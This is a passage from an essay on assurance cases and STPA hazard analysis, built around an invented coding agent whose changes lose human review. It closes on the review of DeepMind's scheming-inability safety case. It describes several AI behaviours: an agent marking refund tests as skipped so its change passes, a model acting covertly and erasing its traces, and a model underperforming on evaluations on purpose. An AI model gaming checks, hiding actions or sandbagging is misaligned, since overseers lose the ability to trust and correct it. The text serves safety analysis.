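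The company can also turn each undercutting defeater into a premise by reversing it. Reversing UC3 produces "The engineers have the authority to refuse", which is part of H. Reversing UC1 produces "The engineers have enough time", and reversing UC4 produces "Engineers spot faults in the agent's code as reliably as in colleagues' code". H leaves out both of these premises.

Asking for undercutting defeaters therefore helps produce candidates for the negation test. Finding them still depends on people's knowledge and imagination, and researchers have begun to study how well people and language models do it.

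Goodenough and colleagues say that every rule joining a claim to the claims below it has at least one undercutting defeater. Their example about testing a program includes a rule joining evidence to a claim that can have no exceptions, but that rule is true by definition. No rule about what engineers notice is true by definition, so if the company can't think of an exception to IR1, it should ask someone else to try.

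### How a closed branch can hide the premise again

In the keypad example, the doubt "Unless the review process was deficient" concerns human review. Goodenough and colleagues remove it with the claim that the review followed accepted practices, but they cite no evidence for that claim. They close the branch there with a shaded circle, which marks the claim as needing no further checking. The example is only an illustration, and a reader can at least see the claim and object to it.

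The payment company could close UM1 in the same way. It would write "The engineers follow the company's review policy" below the doubt, add a shaded circle and report 5|7. The company would then have written down the premise that somebody reads the changes, but marked it as beyond doubt. This may be worse than using an assumption node in GSN, because readers know that an assumption lacks support but may take the higher count as a sign that the company has done some work.

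If a branch depends on what people do, the company should either end it with evidence or leave it open. It should also record the limits of that evidence. If a timing study removed UC1 "for up to 80 readings a day", the growth to 400 changes would plainly reopen it.

In an example from Goodenough, a doubt about human reviewers gets its own box. The evidence is a report from static analysis, in which software searches a program's code for errors without running it. One defeater is that the people who reviewed the possible errors overlooked a real one. An author who thought of static analysis as fully automatic could easily have missed this defeater.

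### What the count measures

The notation 4|7 expresses what the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen called a Baconian probability, which isn't a probability in the ordinary sense. A score of 0|7 means that the company hasn't removed any of its seven doubts, but it doesn't show whether the claim is false. A score of 7|7 means that the company has removed every doubt it thought of. A score of 2|4 can't be simplified to 1|2, because that would drop two of the doubts.

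The 2012 report compares the two kinds of probability using a program made of four blocks of code. Each block has a one in a thousand chance of containing an error that makes it fail every time it runs. Before any testing, the chance that the program has no such errors is 0.999⁴, or about 0.996. One successful test that runs three of the blocks raises this only slightly, to 0.999. The same test raises the Baconian score from 0|4 to 3|4. Goodenough and colleagues think the Baconian score gives more insight into why the test should increase confidence. Someone deciding whether to release the program might reasonably care more about the 0.996 chance that it has no such errors.

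The count gives every doubt the same weight, which the 2012 report acknowledges as a problem for further work. Suppose the payment company keeps its rule of two approvals when the agent reaches 400 changes a day. The four removed doubts stay removed, so the count is still 4|7, even though the engineers have ten times as much to read. UM1 and UC1 have become far more serious, but the count doesn't change because they were already open. By 2015 Goodenough also referred to the probability that a defeater had been eliminated, which could fall as counter-evidence appeared. This allows for degrees of doubt but requires someone to estimate the probabilities.

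The score also depends on how the author divides the doubts. If the company combined UC1, UC2 and UC3 into "Unless the engineers lacked time, information or authority", the combined doubt would stay open because UC1 is open. The score would drop from 4|7 to 2|5, although the review had not changed.

Three doubts remain in either version, and Goodenough and colleagues say they are mainly interested in the doubts that remain. That number would also change if the company divided UC4 into separate doubts about payments, refunds and currency conversion, which would leave five residual doubts instead of three.

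The list may also be incomplete. A company that never thought of UC4 would report 4|6, which looks slightly better than 4|7. If managers or regulators set a target for the score, they would reward authors for leaving doubts out. *Integrating confidence and assurance arguments* warns against hiding deficits to make an assurance case look better. Instead of giving its managers a score, the payment company would do better to tell them that nobody knows whether engineers can spot the agent's faults.

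### Side-claims and defeaters in Assurance 2.0

Assurance 2.0 is a method for writing assurance cases in which every step should be deductive, so that if the supporting claims are true, the claim above them must be true. Few steps in a safety case meet this standard without help. The author therefore adds a side-claim, which states what else has to be true for the step to work. The logic of each step is:

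(side-claim AND all supporting claims) → claim above

Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024), in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*, illustrate this with a newly installed electric light. The supporting claims are that the bulb, the switch and the wiring are OK, and the side-claim is that nothing else needs considering. A sceptic could object that the light works now but may soon fail, and the side-claim is the obvious claim to challenge.

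For the payment company, a supporting claim might be "Two engineers approve every change". The side-claim might be "Engineers who approve a change have read it, with enough time, information and authority to find and block at least 80% of serious defects". Without the side-claim, the supporting claim does not establish G3, and a careful reviewer should reject the inference.

Assurance 2.0 also separates what the evidence measures from what the author wants to conclude. The approval log supports the measured claim that every change has two approvals. The more useful claim, that two engineers read every change, needs another step. To judge that step, the report suggests a measure such as this one, proposed by the statistician I. J. Good:

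log [P(E | C) / P(E | not C)]

The log-likelihood ratio compares how likely the evidence E would be if the claim C were true with how likely it would be if C were false. If the engineers read every change, the approval log would almost certainly show two approvals for each, so let P(E | C) be 1. If they approved changes without reading them, the log would probably look much the same, so let P(E | not C) be 0.95. The natural logarithm of 1/0.95 is about 0.05, which is so close to zero that the log hardly helps to decide whether anyone read the changes. A trial with planted defects would help much more, because engineers who weren't reading would find very few of them.

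Anyone can attach a defeater to any part of the argument, starting with a doubt as vague as "I think there is something wrong here". Someone then investigates and builds a smaller argument, called a subcase, for or against the doubt. If the subcase refutes the defeater, the original argument stands, and the authors can keep the exchange as commentary. If it confirms the defeater, they have to either revise the argument, and perhaps the system, or justify accepting the problem as an insignificant residual risk.

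The method has rules for how a doubt spreads. It rates each claim as true, false or unsupported:

- A claim is true if its side-claim and all its supporting claims are true. Otherwise it is usually unsupported.
- An ordinary defeater that is confirmed, or that nobody has finished investigating, makes the claim it affects unsupported.
- A refuted defeater has no effect.

One open doubt about whether the engineers have time therefore makes the side-claim unsupported, which in turn makes G3 unsupported, and then G1, the top claim that the agent's changes won't cause a serious outage. The four doubts the company has already removed don't change this. "Unsupported" is also the right rating once the agent starts merging its own work, since G3 may still be true. Even when a supporting claim is false, the claim above it is only unsupported, because the failure of one argument for a claim doesn't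 show that the claim is false. When the report appeared in 2024, the accompanying software couldn't yet handle claims rated false.

The human-review premise can still escape scrutiny in two ways. First, an author may designate a claim as an assumption, with a written justification, and the rules then count it as true. If the payment company enters its side-claim this way, everything above it can pass. Second, the software treats each step as sound until somebody attaches a defeater, so an argument that nobody has read critically gets the same result as one that survived a hard review. Bloomfield and colleagues expect people to judge the written justification for every step. Their method therefore also depends on human review, and safety assessors need time, understanding and independence as much as the payment company's engineers do.

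### Whether to argue for safety or against danger

Assurance 2.0 favours a positive case, which argues that the system has some good property. Defeaters are temporary challenges, and the developers should refute each one or accept it as a residual risk before they submit the case. The report quotes a colleague, Shankar, as saying that "an assurance argument is a brief, not a debate". The software can hide old defeaters from readers who don't want to see them.

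Bloomfield and colleagues accept that arguing the opposite side can counter confirmation bias, so they also provide an exact defeater, which is the negation of a claim. For G3 it would be "The company catches fewer than 80% of seriously defective changes before release". The company would list every way this could be true and try to refute them all. Refuting the exact defeater would establish G3.

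Proponents of eliminative argumentation want to structure the argument mainly around doubts. One reason, according to Goodenough and colleagues, is that a successful test means nothing until we know which doubt it removes. Ten thousand approvals in a safety case do not remove UM1, and adding more would not help. A list of doubts also shows later readers why the author collected particular evidence and what is still unresolved.

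BlackBerry QNX, which makes operating systems, switched from GSN and a statistical model to the eliminative method for a certification in 2018. It says the method let people question an argument's structure as well as its evidence, and seemed to make the case more honest. This is the company's own account, and its earlier cases had also satisfied the auditors. Bloomfield and colleagues cite other reports of success on real systems, including one about the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider at CERN.

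I would choose whichever style the engineers will actually keep up to date

The list of doubts matters most after the safety case has been approved. An engineer who is about to change the agent's permissions needs to see that R1 and UC3 were refuted only because of the current settings. If the company deletes or hides its refuted defeaters, the engineer won't have that warning.

### Challenges in Goal Structuring Notation

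Version 3 of the GSN standard has a dialectic extension that lets people draw objections on the diagram. A dashed arrow called Challenges runs from a goal or solution to the part of the argument it disputes, which can be any element or relationship between elements. A cross marks that part as Defeated. If someone successfully challenges the objection, the original part becomes valid again.

The payment company can use this on its assumption node, A1, which states H. Although an assumption can't have evidence in its favour, anyone can attach evidence against it. An engineer could add a solution that refers to this month's merge log, which shows the agent merging its own changes, and draw a Challenges arrow from that solution to A1. A1 would then get a cross.

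The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group warns that people can easily challenge evidence when they should challenge how the author uses it. If an assessor put a cross on the old review record, the company could rightly reply that the record is accurate. The assessor should challenge the inference from the record to G3. Where several goals jointly support a claim, GSN doesn't allow a challenge to just one of the connecting arrows, so the assessor has to challenge the strategy that joins the goals, adding a strategy if there isn't one. In the payment case this is S2, the argument from the past performance of the review process.

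GSN has no fixed rule for how defeat spreads. The Working Group leaves this to expert judgement and recommends recording the reasons. In its example, a claim rests on separate arguments about the product, the process and field experience. When the argument from field experience fails, the claim still stands, with weaker support. This flexibility suits a claim with several independent lines of support, but it also lets the company put a cross on A1 and leave G3 and G1 unmarked. Under the rules of Assurance 2.0, G3 and G1 would both become unsupported until somebody repaired the argument.

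The two communities also use some of the same words differently. In its guidance on the extension, the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group uses "rebuttal" for a challenge that has a supporting argument, and "undercutting" for a challenge that introduces additional facts. Pollock uses "rebutting" for a defeater that attacks the conclusion, and "undercutting" for one that attacks the connection between the conclusion and the reasons for it. The working group acknowledges that another section of the standard uses the terms differently, and promises to resolve this in the next version. Until then, a reviewer who writes "undercut" on a GSN diagram should also say whether the objection is to the claim, the evidence or the step between them.

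## Finding the premise with STPA and watching whether it still holds

An engineer who looks for defeaters starts from a written claim, such as G3 (the company catches defective changes before release). In System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), the analyst starts from the harm that the company wants to prevent and works out who or what has to act to prevent it. The analyst doesn't need the safety case for this, and so can find H, the premise that two engineers read every change and can block it, even if it isn't written there.

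STPA grew out of Nancy Leveson's accident research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. She holds that an accident can happen even when no component has failed, because the components interact in a way that nobody controlled. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives the Mars Polar Lander as an example. Its legs produced false signals as they unfolded, so the software registered a touchdown and shut down the engines while the spacecraft was still 40 metres above the surface.

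### The four steps

An analyst who uses STPA works through four steps:

1. List the losses that the people involved want to avoid, and the hazards that could lead to them. A hazard is a state of the system that will cause a loss if conditions outside the system are bad enough.
2. Draw a control structure, a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system. Arrows pointing down are commands, and arrows pointing up are feedback.
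3. For each command, look for circumstances in which giving it, or failing to give it, would create a hazard. These are unsafe control actions.
4. Work out why each unsafe control action might happen, and why a safe command might have no effect. The answers are loss scenarios.

At the payment company, the first step might produce this list:

- L1: Customers cannot pay.
- L2: Customers pay the wrong amount.
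- HZ1: The live service runs code with a serious defect, which can lead to L1 or L2.
- HZ2: The live service goes without a fix that it urgently needs, which can lead to L1 or L2.

Leveson and Thomas advise against naming a component or a cause in a hazard, as in "operator is distracted", because this narrows the search too early. HZ1 therefore mentions neither the agent nor the engineers. The analyst then reverses each hazard to get a safety constraint. HZ1 becomes "The live service must not run code with a serious defect", and something in the control structure has to enforce it.

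### The reviewer as a controller

In a control structure, people and software are modeled the same way, as controllers. Each controller has commands it can give, a way of choosing between them, and a process model, which is its set of beliefs about the thing it controls. Feedback updates those beliefs. The Mars lander's software had a process model that was wrong about whether the spacecraft had landed.

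Besides writing "human review" on the diagram, an analyst who follows the method therefore has to ask what an engineer must believe to approve a change correctly, and what the engineer would see if that belief were false.

While the agent makes 40 changes a day and two engineers approve each one, the company's control structure looks like this:

| Controller | What it controls | Commands | Feedback |
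|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering manager | The engineers and the agent's permissions | Set the review rule; assign work | Number of merges; incident reports |
| Reviewing engineers | The agent's changes | Approve; reject | The code; the agent's description of it; test results |
| Reviewing engineers | The live service | Undo a release | Alarms; customer complaints |
| Coding agent | The shared codebase | Edit files; propose a change | File contents; test results |
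| Test software | The merge | Block a change that fails a test | Result of each test |

Drawing the diagram can be enough to expose a flaw, such as a controller that lacks the feedback it needs to choose safe commands. The manager is such a controller, deciding how much work to give the agent partly on the belief that two engineers read every change. If the engineers started approving changes unread, merge counts would look the same, and incident reports would show the problem only after the damage. H, which the safety case leaves out, is therefore also a belief in the manager's process model, and almost no feedback supports it.

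An arrow on the diagram means only that a command or report can travel that way. Leveson and Thomas stress that it does not guarantee that the command will be right or obeyed, or that the report will be accurate. The third and fourth steps deal with those questions.

### Unsafe ways to approve and reject

A command can be unsafe in four ways. The controller may fail to give it, give it when it is dangerous, give it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or keep it in force for too long or too short a time. For the engineers' two commands, the analyst might write:

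| Type | Approve | Reject |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The engineers do not approve a sound repair during an outage (HZ2) | An engineer does not reject a seriously defective change that two colleagues have approved (HZ1) |
| Given | An engineer approves a change with a serious defect (HZ1) | An engineer rejects a sound repair during an outage (HZ2) |
| Wrong time or order | An engineer approves a change that the agent is still editing (HZ1) | An engineer rejects a defective change after its release (HZ1) |
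| Too long or too short | A standing approval for documentation stays in force after the live service starts to read settings from the same folder (HZ1) | An engineer lifts a standing block on the agent's changes before anyone has repaired the fault behind it (HZ1) |

The entries for duration concern standing commands, because approving or rejecting a single change happens at one moment. The rules that Claude Code users write to skip prompts are standing approvals.

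Leveson and Thomas say these four types are provably complete. But the analyst still has to think of the circumstances, and a table with all eight cells filled can omit the circumstance that causes an accident.

Each entry describes the actual circumstances. An entry such as "An engineer approves a change that she wrongly thinks is sound" would mix the unsafe action with its cause, which the analyst looks for in the fourth step.

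The agent needs a table too, and one entry would be "The agent proposes a change with a serious defect". The analyst can't leave this out on the grounds that an engineer will catch the defect. Leveson and Thomas treat STPA as a worst-case method, so an unsafe action stays in the table even when a safeguard exists, and the analyst makes no assumption about how well people will respond. Boeing's hazard rating for the 737 MAX's MCAS software depended on an assumption about how well pilots would respond.

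### Tracing an approval to a false belief

Take the entry "An engineer approves a change with a serious defect", and suppose that the defect makes the service send some refunds twice. The analyst works backwards from the approval:

- **Belief:** The engineer thinks that the tests have checked refunds.
- **Feedback:** The review page shows a green tick and the words "All tests passed".
- **True state:** The agent's change also marked the refund tests as ones to skip, so they never ran.

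The tick is accurate, because every test that ran did pass. Leveson and Thomas describe the same problem in aircraft brakes, where sensors correctly report that the wheels have stopped turning, but the wheels are locked and sliding along the runway. In the payment example, the engineer paid attention and the review page worked as designed, so a company would not find the cause by looking for careless staff or broken software. It could instead show skipped tests on the review page and prevent the agent from altering a test in the same change as the code that test covers.

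The engineer misread correct feedback. Her process model could also be wrong for other reasons:

- The feedback is incorrect. The agent's description says that the change affects only the wording of receipts.
- The feedback comes too late. A report of double refunds reaches her after she has approved ten similar changes.
- The feedback doesn't exist. Nothing tells her how many defects she misses.

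The missing feedback about the engineer's own mistakes is probably the hardest to notice. An engineer who misses half of all defects may see nearly the same screens and messages as one who misses a tenth, until something goes visibly wrong.

A sound decision can also have no effect. An engineer might correctly reject a change, and the agent might then propose the same edit under a new title to two other engineers, who approve it.

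Requiring two readers creates a new risk. Leveson (2015), in *A Systems Approach to Risk Management Through Leading Safety Indicators*, warns that when two controllers are responsible for the same thing, each may assume the other is doing the work. Both readers could then log approvals without either having read carefully.

### Removing the reviewer

The company now lets the agent merge its own changes. The analyst deletes "Approve" and "Reject" from the engineers' commands on the diagram and adds "Merge" to the agent's. The engineers can still undo a release after an alarm, and the test software still blocks any change that fails a test.

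The analyst then looks for a controller that enforces each constraint derived from the unsafe control actions and loss scenarios.

| Constraint | Who enforced it before | Who enforces it now |
|---|---|---|
| Before merge, a controller must block a defective change that fails a test | Test software | Test software |
| Before merge, a controller must block a seriously defective change that passes every test | Engineers | Nobody |
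| Before merge, a controller must block a change that weakens or skips the tests | Engineers | Nobody |
| A controller must end a permission to merge certain files once those files affect the live service | Engineers | Nobody |
| A controller must keep the agent's changes out while a fault in its work awaits repair | Engineers | The manager, by withdrawing the agent's permission |
| An urgent fix must reach the live service in time | Engineers | The agent, probably faster than before |

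Three constraints no longer have anyone to enforce them. The engineers used to enforce them by reading each change before the merge, with the power to block it. This is premise H, which the company can now write down without ever having looked at the wording of G3.

This comparison can find a premise that nobody has suggested, which the negation test can't do. An analyst with a control structure can delete each controller in turn and see which constraints lose their support. For instance, deleting the test software would reveal the premise that the tests run on every change.

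The last row of the table supports the company's decision. Human reviewers can delay an urgent repair, and STPA treats that delay as a hazard, just like a missed defect.

This analysis would have helped the company most before it changed the permissions. Leveson and Thomas are sceptical of safety cases written after the fact, which they associate with a culture of compliance and little effect on the product. If the company had compared the two diagrams first, the three constraints would have been requirements for the new arrangement. It might have kept human approval for changes to tests, for example, while letting the agent merge other work.

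The comparison does not show one important change, growth in the agent's output. Suppose the company still requires two approvals, but the agent goes from 40 changes a day to 400. The diagrams before and after are identical because the engineers have the same commands and feedback. The growth matters only in the fourth step, where lack of time could explain why an engineer approves a defective change. An analyst who finished that step at 40 changes a day would have no particular reason to return to it.

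### Assumptions about the operating context

To address this problem, Leveson proposes recording the conditions a design depends on and checking them while the system is in use. Her main example is TCAS, a device that warns pilots of a possible collision and tells them to climb or descend. She and her students helped with its certification in the early 1990s, and she later wrote out the assumptions behind its design.

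One requirement is that TCAS work in traffic of up to 0.3 aircraft per square nautical mile, or 24 aircraft within five nautical miles. The recorded assumption is that traffic might reach this density by 1990 and would not exceed it for the next 20 years. Many of the device's calculations depend on that figure, so somebody has to monitor traffic density and revisit the design if it exceeds the limit. The payment company could similarly have written "The agent proposes about 40 changes a day" beside H. Anyone who saw the figure reach 100 would then have known to re-examine H.

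A new safeguard can introduce new assumptions. The designers of TCAS worried that its instructions might distract pilots during take-off, so they let pilots switch to a mode that hides them. This is safe only if pilots limit the mode to take-off and final approach to parallel runways. If the payment company gave its engineers an emergency button to merge a repair without review, it would have to record the assumption that they press it only during outages, and count how often they press it.

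Two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, in 2002, after people had stopped working as the system's designers assumed. The Swiss control centre was supposed to have two controllers on duty, but for some time had not followed this rule at night. One of the airlines was supposed to train its pilots to follow TCAS when it contradicted a controller, but had not done so for a long time. Apparently nobody was checking. Leveson argues that these lapses could have served as warnings that the safety arrangements were degrading. The staffing rule is close to H, since both require two people and can lapse without any change to the equipment or the documents.

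### Indicators and signposts for human review

Leveson turned this idea into a monitoring programme, borrowing several terms from RAND's assumption-based planning. In this programme, a leading indicator is a warning sign that an assumption has failed or is weakening. For each indicator, the organisation records which assumption the indicator tests, how and when to check it, and what to do if the assumption no longer holds.

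The programme also includes three kinds of preparation, which the payment company could apply to H as follows:

- Shaping actions help to keep the assumption true. The company could make the codebase refuse any merge without two approvals, and cap the number of changes the agent may propose in a day.
- Hedging actions prepare for its failure. The company could install software that reverses a release as soon as payments start to fail.
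- Signposts are foreseeable changes that trigger a fresh look at the safeguards. The company could name three, which are a new permission for the agent, a new model version, and a week in which the agent averages more than 60 changes a day.

Each change gets two 15-minute readings, so 60 changes a day take 30 hours of engineers' time, compared with 20 hours for 40 changes. Once the signpost was triggered, the manager would have to say where the extra ten hours were coming from. The signpost would be triggered long before the agent reached 400 changes, and the one for new permissions would be triggered before the agent merged anything by itself.

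Signposts work only for changes that somebody foresaw. To notice the others, the company has to measure human review directly. The three indicators below use invented thresholds and assume the agent still makes about 40 changes a day.

| Indicator | How and when to check | Threshold | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of changes that two engineers read before merge | Each week, from records of who opened every changed file | Below 95% | Cap the agent's changes at the number the engineers read that week, and reopen the claim that they read every change |
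| Median reading time | Each week, from the same records | Below 10 minutes | Lower the cap until the median recovers, and run the next trial of planted defects early |
| Planted defects that the engineers find | Each month, with 20 defects that a coordinator withdraws before merge | 12 or fewer | Stop the agent's changes to code that moves money until the company knows the cause, and reopen the claim that engineers find 80% of serious defects |

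The 95% threshold allows one unread change in 20, the same small lapse as in the earlier confidence argument, and the company has decided it can tolerate that for a week. If the alarm sounded for every unread change, people would soon ignore it.

Reading time is easy to record but can be misleading. A page can be open without anyone reading it, and nearly half of the readings could last only a few seconds each without changing the median. The company should also look at the shortest readings and at whether the changes are getting longer.

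If the company required engineers to find at least 16 of 20 planted defects, to match its claimed detection rate of 80%, engineers who really do find 80% of defects would fall short by chance in about 37% of months, assuming that the planted defects are about equally hard to find. If the alarm is instead triggered when they find 12 or fewer, false alarms occur in about 3% of months. A fall in the true rate to 50% would then trigger the alarm in about 87% of months. A fall to 60% would trigger it in only 58% of months, so the company might not learn of it until the second or third trial.

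Leveson distrusts numerical estimates of human error. She prefers to ask only whether an assumption is vulnerable and, if it is, to protect against its failure. The trial is consistent with this advice if the company treats the result as a measurement of recent performance, but not if it uses a good result in March to predict performance in December and stops testing.

A fourth indicator, the number of changes waiting to be read, might give an earlier warning than these three. After the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, NASA set up an independent authority to approve exceptions to its technical requirements. Leveson applied STPA to this arrangement and found that waivers could become routine, or that approvals could take so long that engineers would start to work around them. Both problems had contributed to the Columbia accident. She proposed tracking how long approvals took. At the payment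 company, the queue of unread changes would probably have grown before anyone skipped a reading, and a long queue puts pressure on a company to drop human review.

Collecting more numbers doesn't necessarily help. NASA's shuttle programme collected 600 metrics a month before the Columbia accident, and according to Leveson none of them helped predict it. An organisation can also disable a good indicator. Before the gas release at Bhopal in 1984, the plant stopped running a refrigeration unit that kept a dangerous chemical cool, and raised the alarm temperature to match. The payment company's manager could do the same by lowering the reading-time threshold to three minutes in a busy month.

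Leveson and Thomas recommend writing the response before the indicator is needed, since people tend to explain away bad news that conflicts with their other goals. They also suggest that someone outside the project may have to do the checking. At the payment company, that would mean someone whose deadlines don't depend on the agent's output.

### STPA applied to AI agents

The study closest to the payment example is *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026), which describes an agent that resolves clashes in a user's calendar and emails the people affected. When a medical appointment overlaps with a work meeting, the agent asks whether to move the meeting, and the user agrees. The agent then reveals the nature of the appointment in an email to colleagues. The user had approved the new meeting time, but the harm came from the email.

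Doshi and colleagues adapted STPA to find such problems. They list the people affected, ask what each of them values, count a violation of any of those values as a loss, and look for behaviour that could cause one. In this example, they derive a requirement to keep private details that the user has not authorised out of the emails. They then turn the requirement into a rule that software outside the agent can enforce on every tool call.

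To limit approval fatigue, they would block some actions outright, require others, allow safe ones without asking, and have the user confirm only those that are ambiguous or high-stakes. This should leave the user with fewer, more important decisions, although the paper doesn't test whether people make those decisions well.

They also built a formal model of the tools and used software to search for sequences of actions that would leak private data. The search quickly found leaks when there were no rules, and found none within its limits once the rules and confirmation steps were in place. The model treats a data transfer as acceptable once the user confirms it, so the result depends on a human-review premise, that a user who confirms has understood what the agent is about to send. The adapted steps don't include a control structure with the user as a controller, where an analyst would ask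 what the user believes and why. The work is also at an early stage, and the software to enforce the rules in real agents was still to come.

People can also control an agent by changing it. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) analyses a system in which data scientists modify the language models that call other software. Its checklist covers the effects of a modification that is absent, incorrect, mistimed, out of sequence, prolonged or stopped early. A modification affects everything the model does afterwards, but it can't stop a particular harmful call. An analyst who drew only the data scientists on the diagram would still need to find out whether anybody approved individual actions.

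*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to an AI tool that carries out safety analyses. The controllers include the on-call engineer, the language model, the checks on its output and the gate that releases the finished report. The hazards found include unlogged calls to the model and reports emailed with unresolved validation errors. Both would weaken human review without removing the human, because an engineer can't later inspect a call that left no record, and someone who reads the emailed report may reasonably believe it passed its checks.

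Reviewers of safety cases have begun to ask for this kind of diagram. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* recommends that reviewers obtain a model of the environment in which an AI system will operate, such as Leveson and Thomas's control structure. DeepMind's published case didn't specify which teams would use its model or what oversight applied to them, so a reviewer would have had to guess who the human controllers were.

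### Objections to the method

The result of an STPA depends on how the analyst draws the control structure. Leveson and Thomas say, however, that an analysis can begin with an incomplete control structure, because the later steps help find missing feedback and commands. They add that many drawing errors do little harm. For example, if an analyst labels a command as feedback, the third step will miss it, but the fourth step also examines missing and delayed feedback and should reach the same scenarios.

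The fourth step depends most on the analyst's imagination. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) presents a more formal way to write loss scenarios, partly to help beginners who get stuck and partly to let reviewers check a set of scenarios for gaps. This should make two analysts' results easier to compare, but it can't supply a fact about the company that neither of them knows.

A more serious difficulty is that if nobody remembers that a certain person checks the agent's work, that person will be missing from the diagram as well as from the safety case. The method offers a partial defence, because the analyst derives the constraints from the hazards and not from the list of known controllers. Suppose an analyst forgets the reviewing engineers. The constraint against merging defective code that passes every test would then have no controller. Since the company's record shows that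 somebody used to stop such code, the analyst would have to ask who did.

The defence fails when another controller seems to be doing the job. In the case of the engineer who runs every change on her own machine out of habit, the diagram shows test software and reviewing engineers, so every constraint appears to have an owner and the analyst has no reason to look for her habit. To find it, the company could take the last 20 serious defects it stopped before release and ask who noticed each one, and how. If she noticed 12 of them, the diagram would need a line for her check.

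STPA also takes work. The payment company's small control structure has eight commands, which gives 32 combinations of command and type of unsafe action to consider, and each unsafe action can have several loss scenarios. Leveson and Thomas say that STPA has required far fewer resources than older methods of hazard analysis, and that it found every scenario those methods found and more. They developed and teach the method, so an independent comparison would be more persuasive. As for the work of recording assumptions, Leveson reports that she wrote the TCAS specification alone, in her spare time, over a few months, though she already knew the system well.

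Language models may reduce the labour. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* found them effective for working systematically through its checklist. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) presents free software that drafts unsafe control actions and loss scenarios. It reports acceptable accuracy, and a human expert judged the answers mostly correct and useful, so somebody still has to find the errors. A company that used such a tool to look for hidden reliance on human review would be relying on a person to review the tool's output, and should include that person in the control structure.

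A company with little time can start with one controller, one command and one controlled process, which Leveson and Thomas say is all an analyst needs to begin. The payment company could start with the agent's command to merge, and ask who can stop the merge and what that person would have to know.

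## A published case: DeepMind's argument and the attack on its oversight premise

The payment company and its safety case are invented. In May 2025 Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a real safety case in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*. They argued that DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims its developer did not intend. Part of the argument compares AI systems with employees, whom companies already oversee. In April 2026 a team of outside reviewers published a detailed attack on that comparison.

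### How the argument fits together

As *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* reconstructs it, DeepMind's top claim is that a given model in a given deployment could not cause severe harm even if its aims differed from its developer's. Two claims support it:

- To cause severe harm, such a model would need both top human-level stealth and at least basic situational awareness.
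- The model does not have both.

Stealth is the ability to act without overseers noticing. Situational awareness means knowing facts about AI models and how people deploy and oversee them, using those facts to pursue an aim, and looking for more. If "Harm" stands for the model being able to cause severe harm, the logic is:

- Harm → (Stealth AND Awareness)
- NOT (Stealth AND Awareness)
- Therefore, NOT Harm

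This argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion must reject one of its two claims. DeepMind supported the second with five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness. In one stealth test, the model has to do something subversive and then remove the traces. In most of the awareness tests, it can finish its task only if it realises it must change a configuration file. Gemini 2.5 Pro did badly on the awareness tests and on the most demanding stealth tests.

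The first claim relies on human oversight. DeepMind reasoned that oversight of employees has historically stopped all but the most skilled from sabotaging or taking over their company. If a company oversees an AI system about as well as it oversees employees, the system would need to be as stealthy as the most skilled of them to do severe harm.

In DeepMind's diagram, this reasoning appears as the claim "Humans subject to default oversight mechanisms cannot cause severe harm". The claim omits the exception for the most skilled people, although the threshold of top human-level stealth comes from that exception. It also covers severe harm of any kind, not just sabotage and takeovers. A company's record of stopping saboteurs is weak evidence of how much damage its honest employees can do by mistake.

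To apply the negation test to this claim, suppose that people under ordinary oversight can cause severe harm without much stealth, and that AI systems can too. The first line of the logic then becomes "Harm → Awareness", and the conclusion no longer follows, because a model with awareness but no stealth could still do harm. DeepMind could repair the argument by showing that Gemini lacks situational awareness, so only the stealth half of the case depends on the oversight claim.

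The reviewers doubted that the awareness half of the argument was enough on its own. Nine of the eleven tests measure the same ability, and a model may not need much awareness if its instructions already contain what it needs to know. They recommended that DeepMind argue the model lacks both abilities.

### Three premises inside the comparison with employees

The reviewers found at least three premises in the comparison. They also listed 20 defeaters for the whole case and marked 10 as already raised by DeepMind. Five of those 10 concern the tests and five concern oversight.

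| Premise | Doubts DeepMind raised | Doubts the reviewers added |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary oversight has been enough to prevent severe harm by insiders | None | It has failed in well-known cases, and DeepMind gives no evidence of how well its reviewers and monitors perform |
| Companies will oversee AI agents at least as closely as employees | Oversight may be weaker, especially when there is a lot of AI-written code to review; economic incentives may discourage strong oversight | DeepMind does not describe the oversight it has in mind |
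| AI systems resemble people in the ways that matter for oversight | They may act faster, have more opportunities to do harm, or have a superhuman skill that reviewers cannot follow | Many copies of one model may fail in the same way |

DeepMind raises serious doubts but does not question the premise about history. People who work under ordinary oversight every day may be especially likely to assume that it works.

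DeepMind stated the oversight claim in a box in the diagram but did not support it. DeepMind labelled the evidence "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found only a short paragraph making the comparison, with no formal threat modelling, worked examples or case studies. A reader who checked only the diagram would have seen a claim with evidence attached.

The argument still depends on a hidden premise. "Default oversight" could mean that somebody reads each of the model's actions before it takes effect, or that somebody looks at a sample of logs a week later. Only the first resembles H, the payment company's premise that two engineers read every change and can block it.

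### How the reviewers worked

The six reviewers used Assurance 2.0 and had little contact with DeepMind. Before they started, the company clarified what the top claim was meant to cover, and near the end it had a chance to comment on a draft.

Each reviewer first read the case alone and wrote down any doubts. The pooled notes already contained many of the problems that the team later developed in detail. Reviewers with more experience of AI and safety assurance had found more of these problems. One early doubt, which the team did not have time to pursue, was whether DeepMind's argument was about what the model couldn't do or about how well people would control it.

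The team then wrote three counter-cases, which are structured arguments that a safety case does not establish its conclusion. A counter-case can succeed without showing that the system is dangerous.

One counter-case is that a model might deliberately do badly on the tests. DeepMind had named this possibility without ruling it out. The reviewers concluded that the results only weakly supported the claim that Gemini lacks the stealth and awareness that would matter in real use.

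Another objection is that DeepMind relied on tests of the product and offered no assurance about the organisation around it. Test scores can't show that a company will keep its oversight at the same level or resist commercial pressure to relax it. For example, the payment company's test result stayed at 2% while its human review disappeared.

### The counter-case on human oversight

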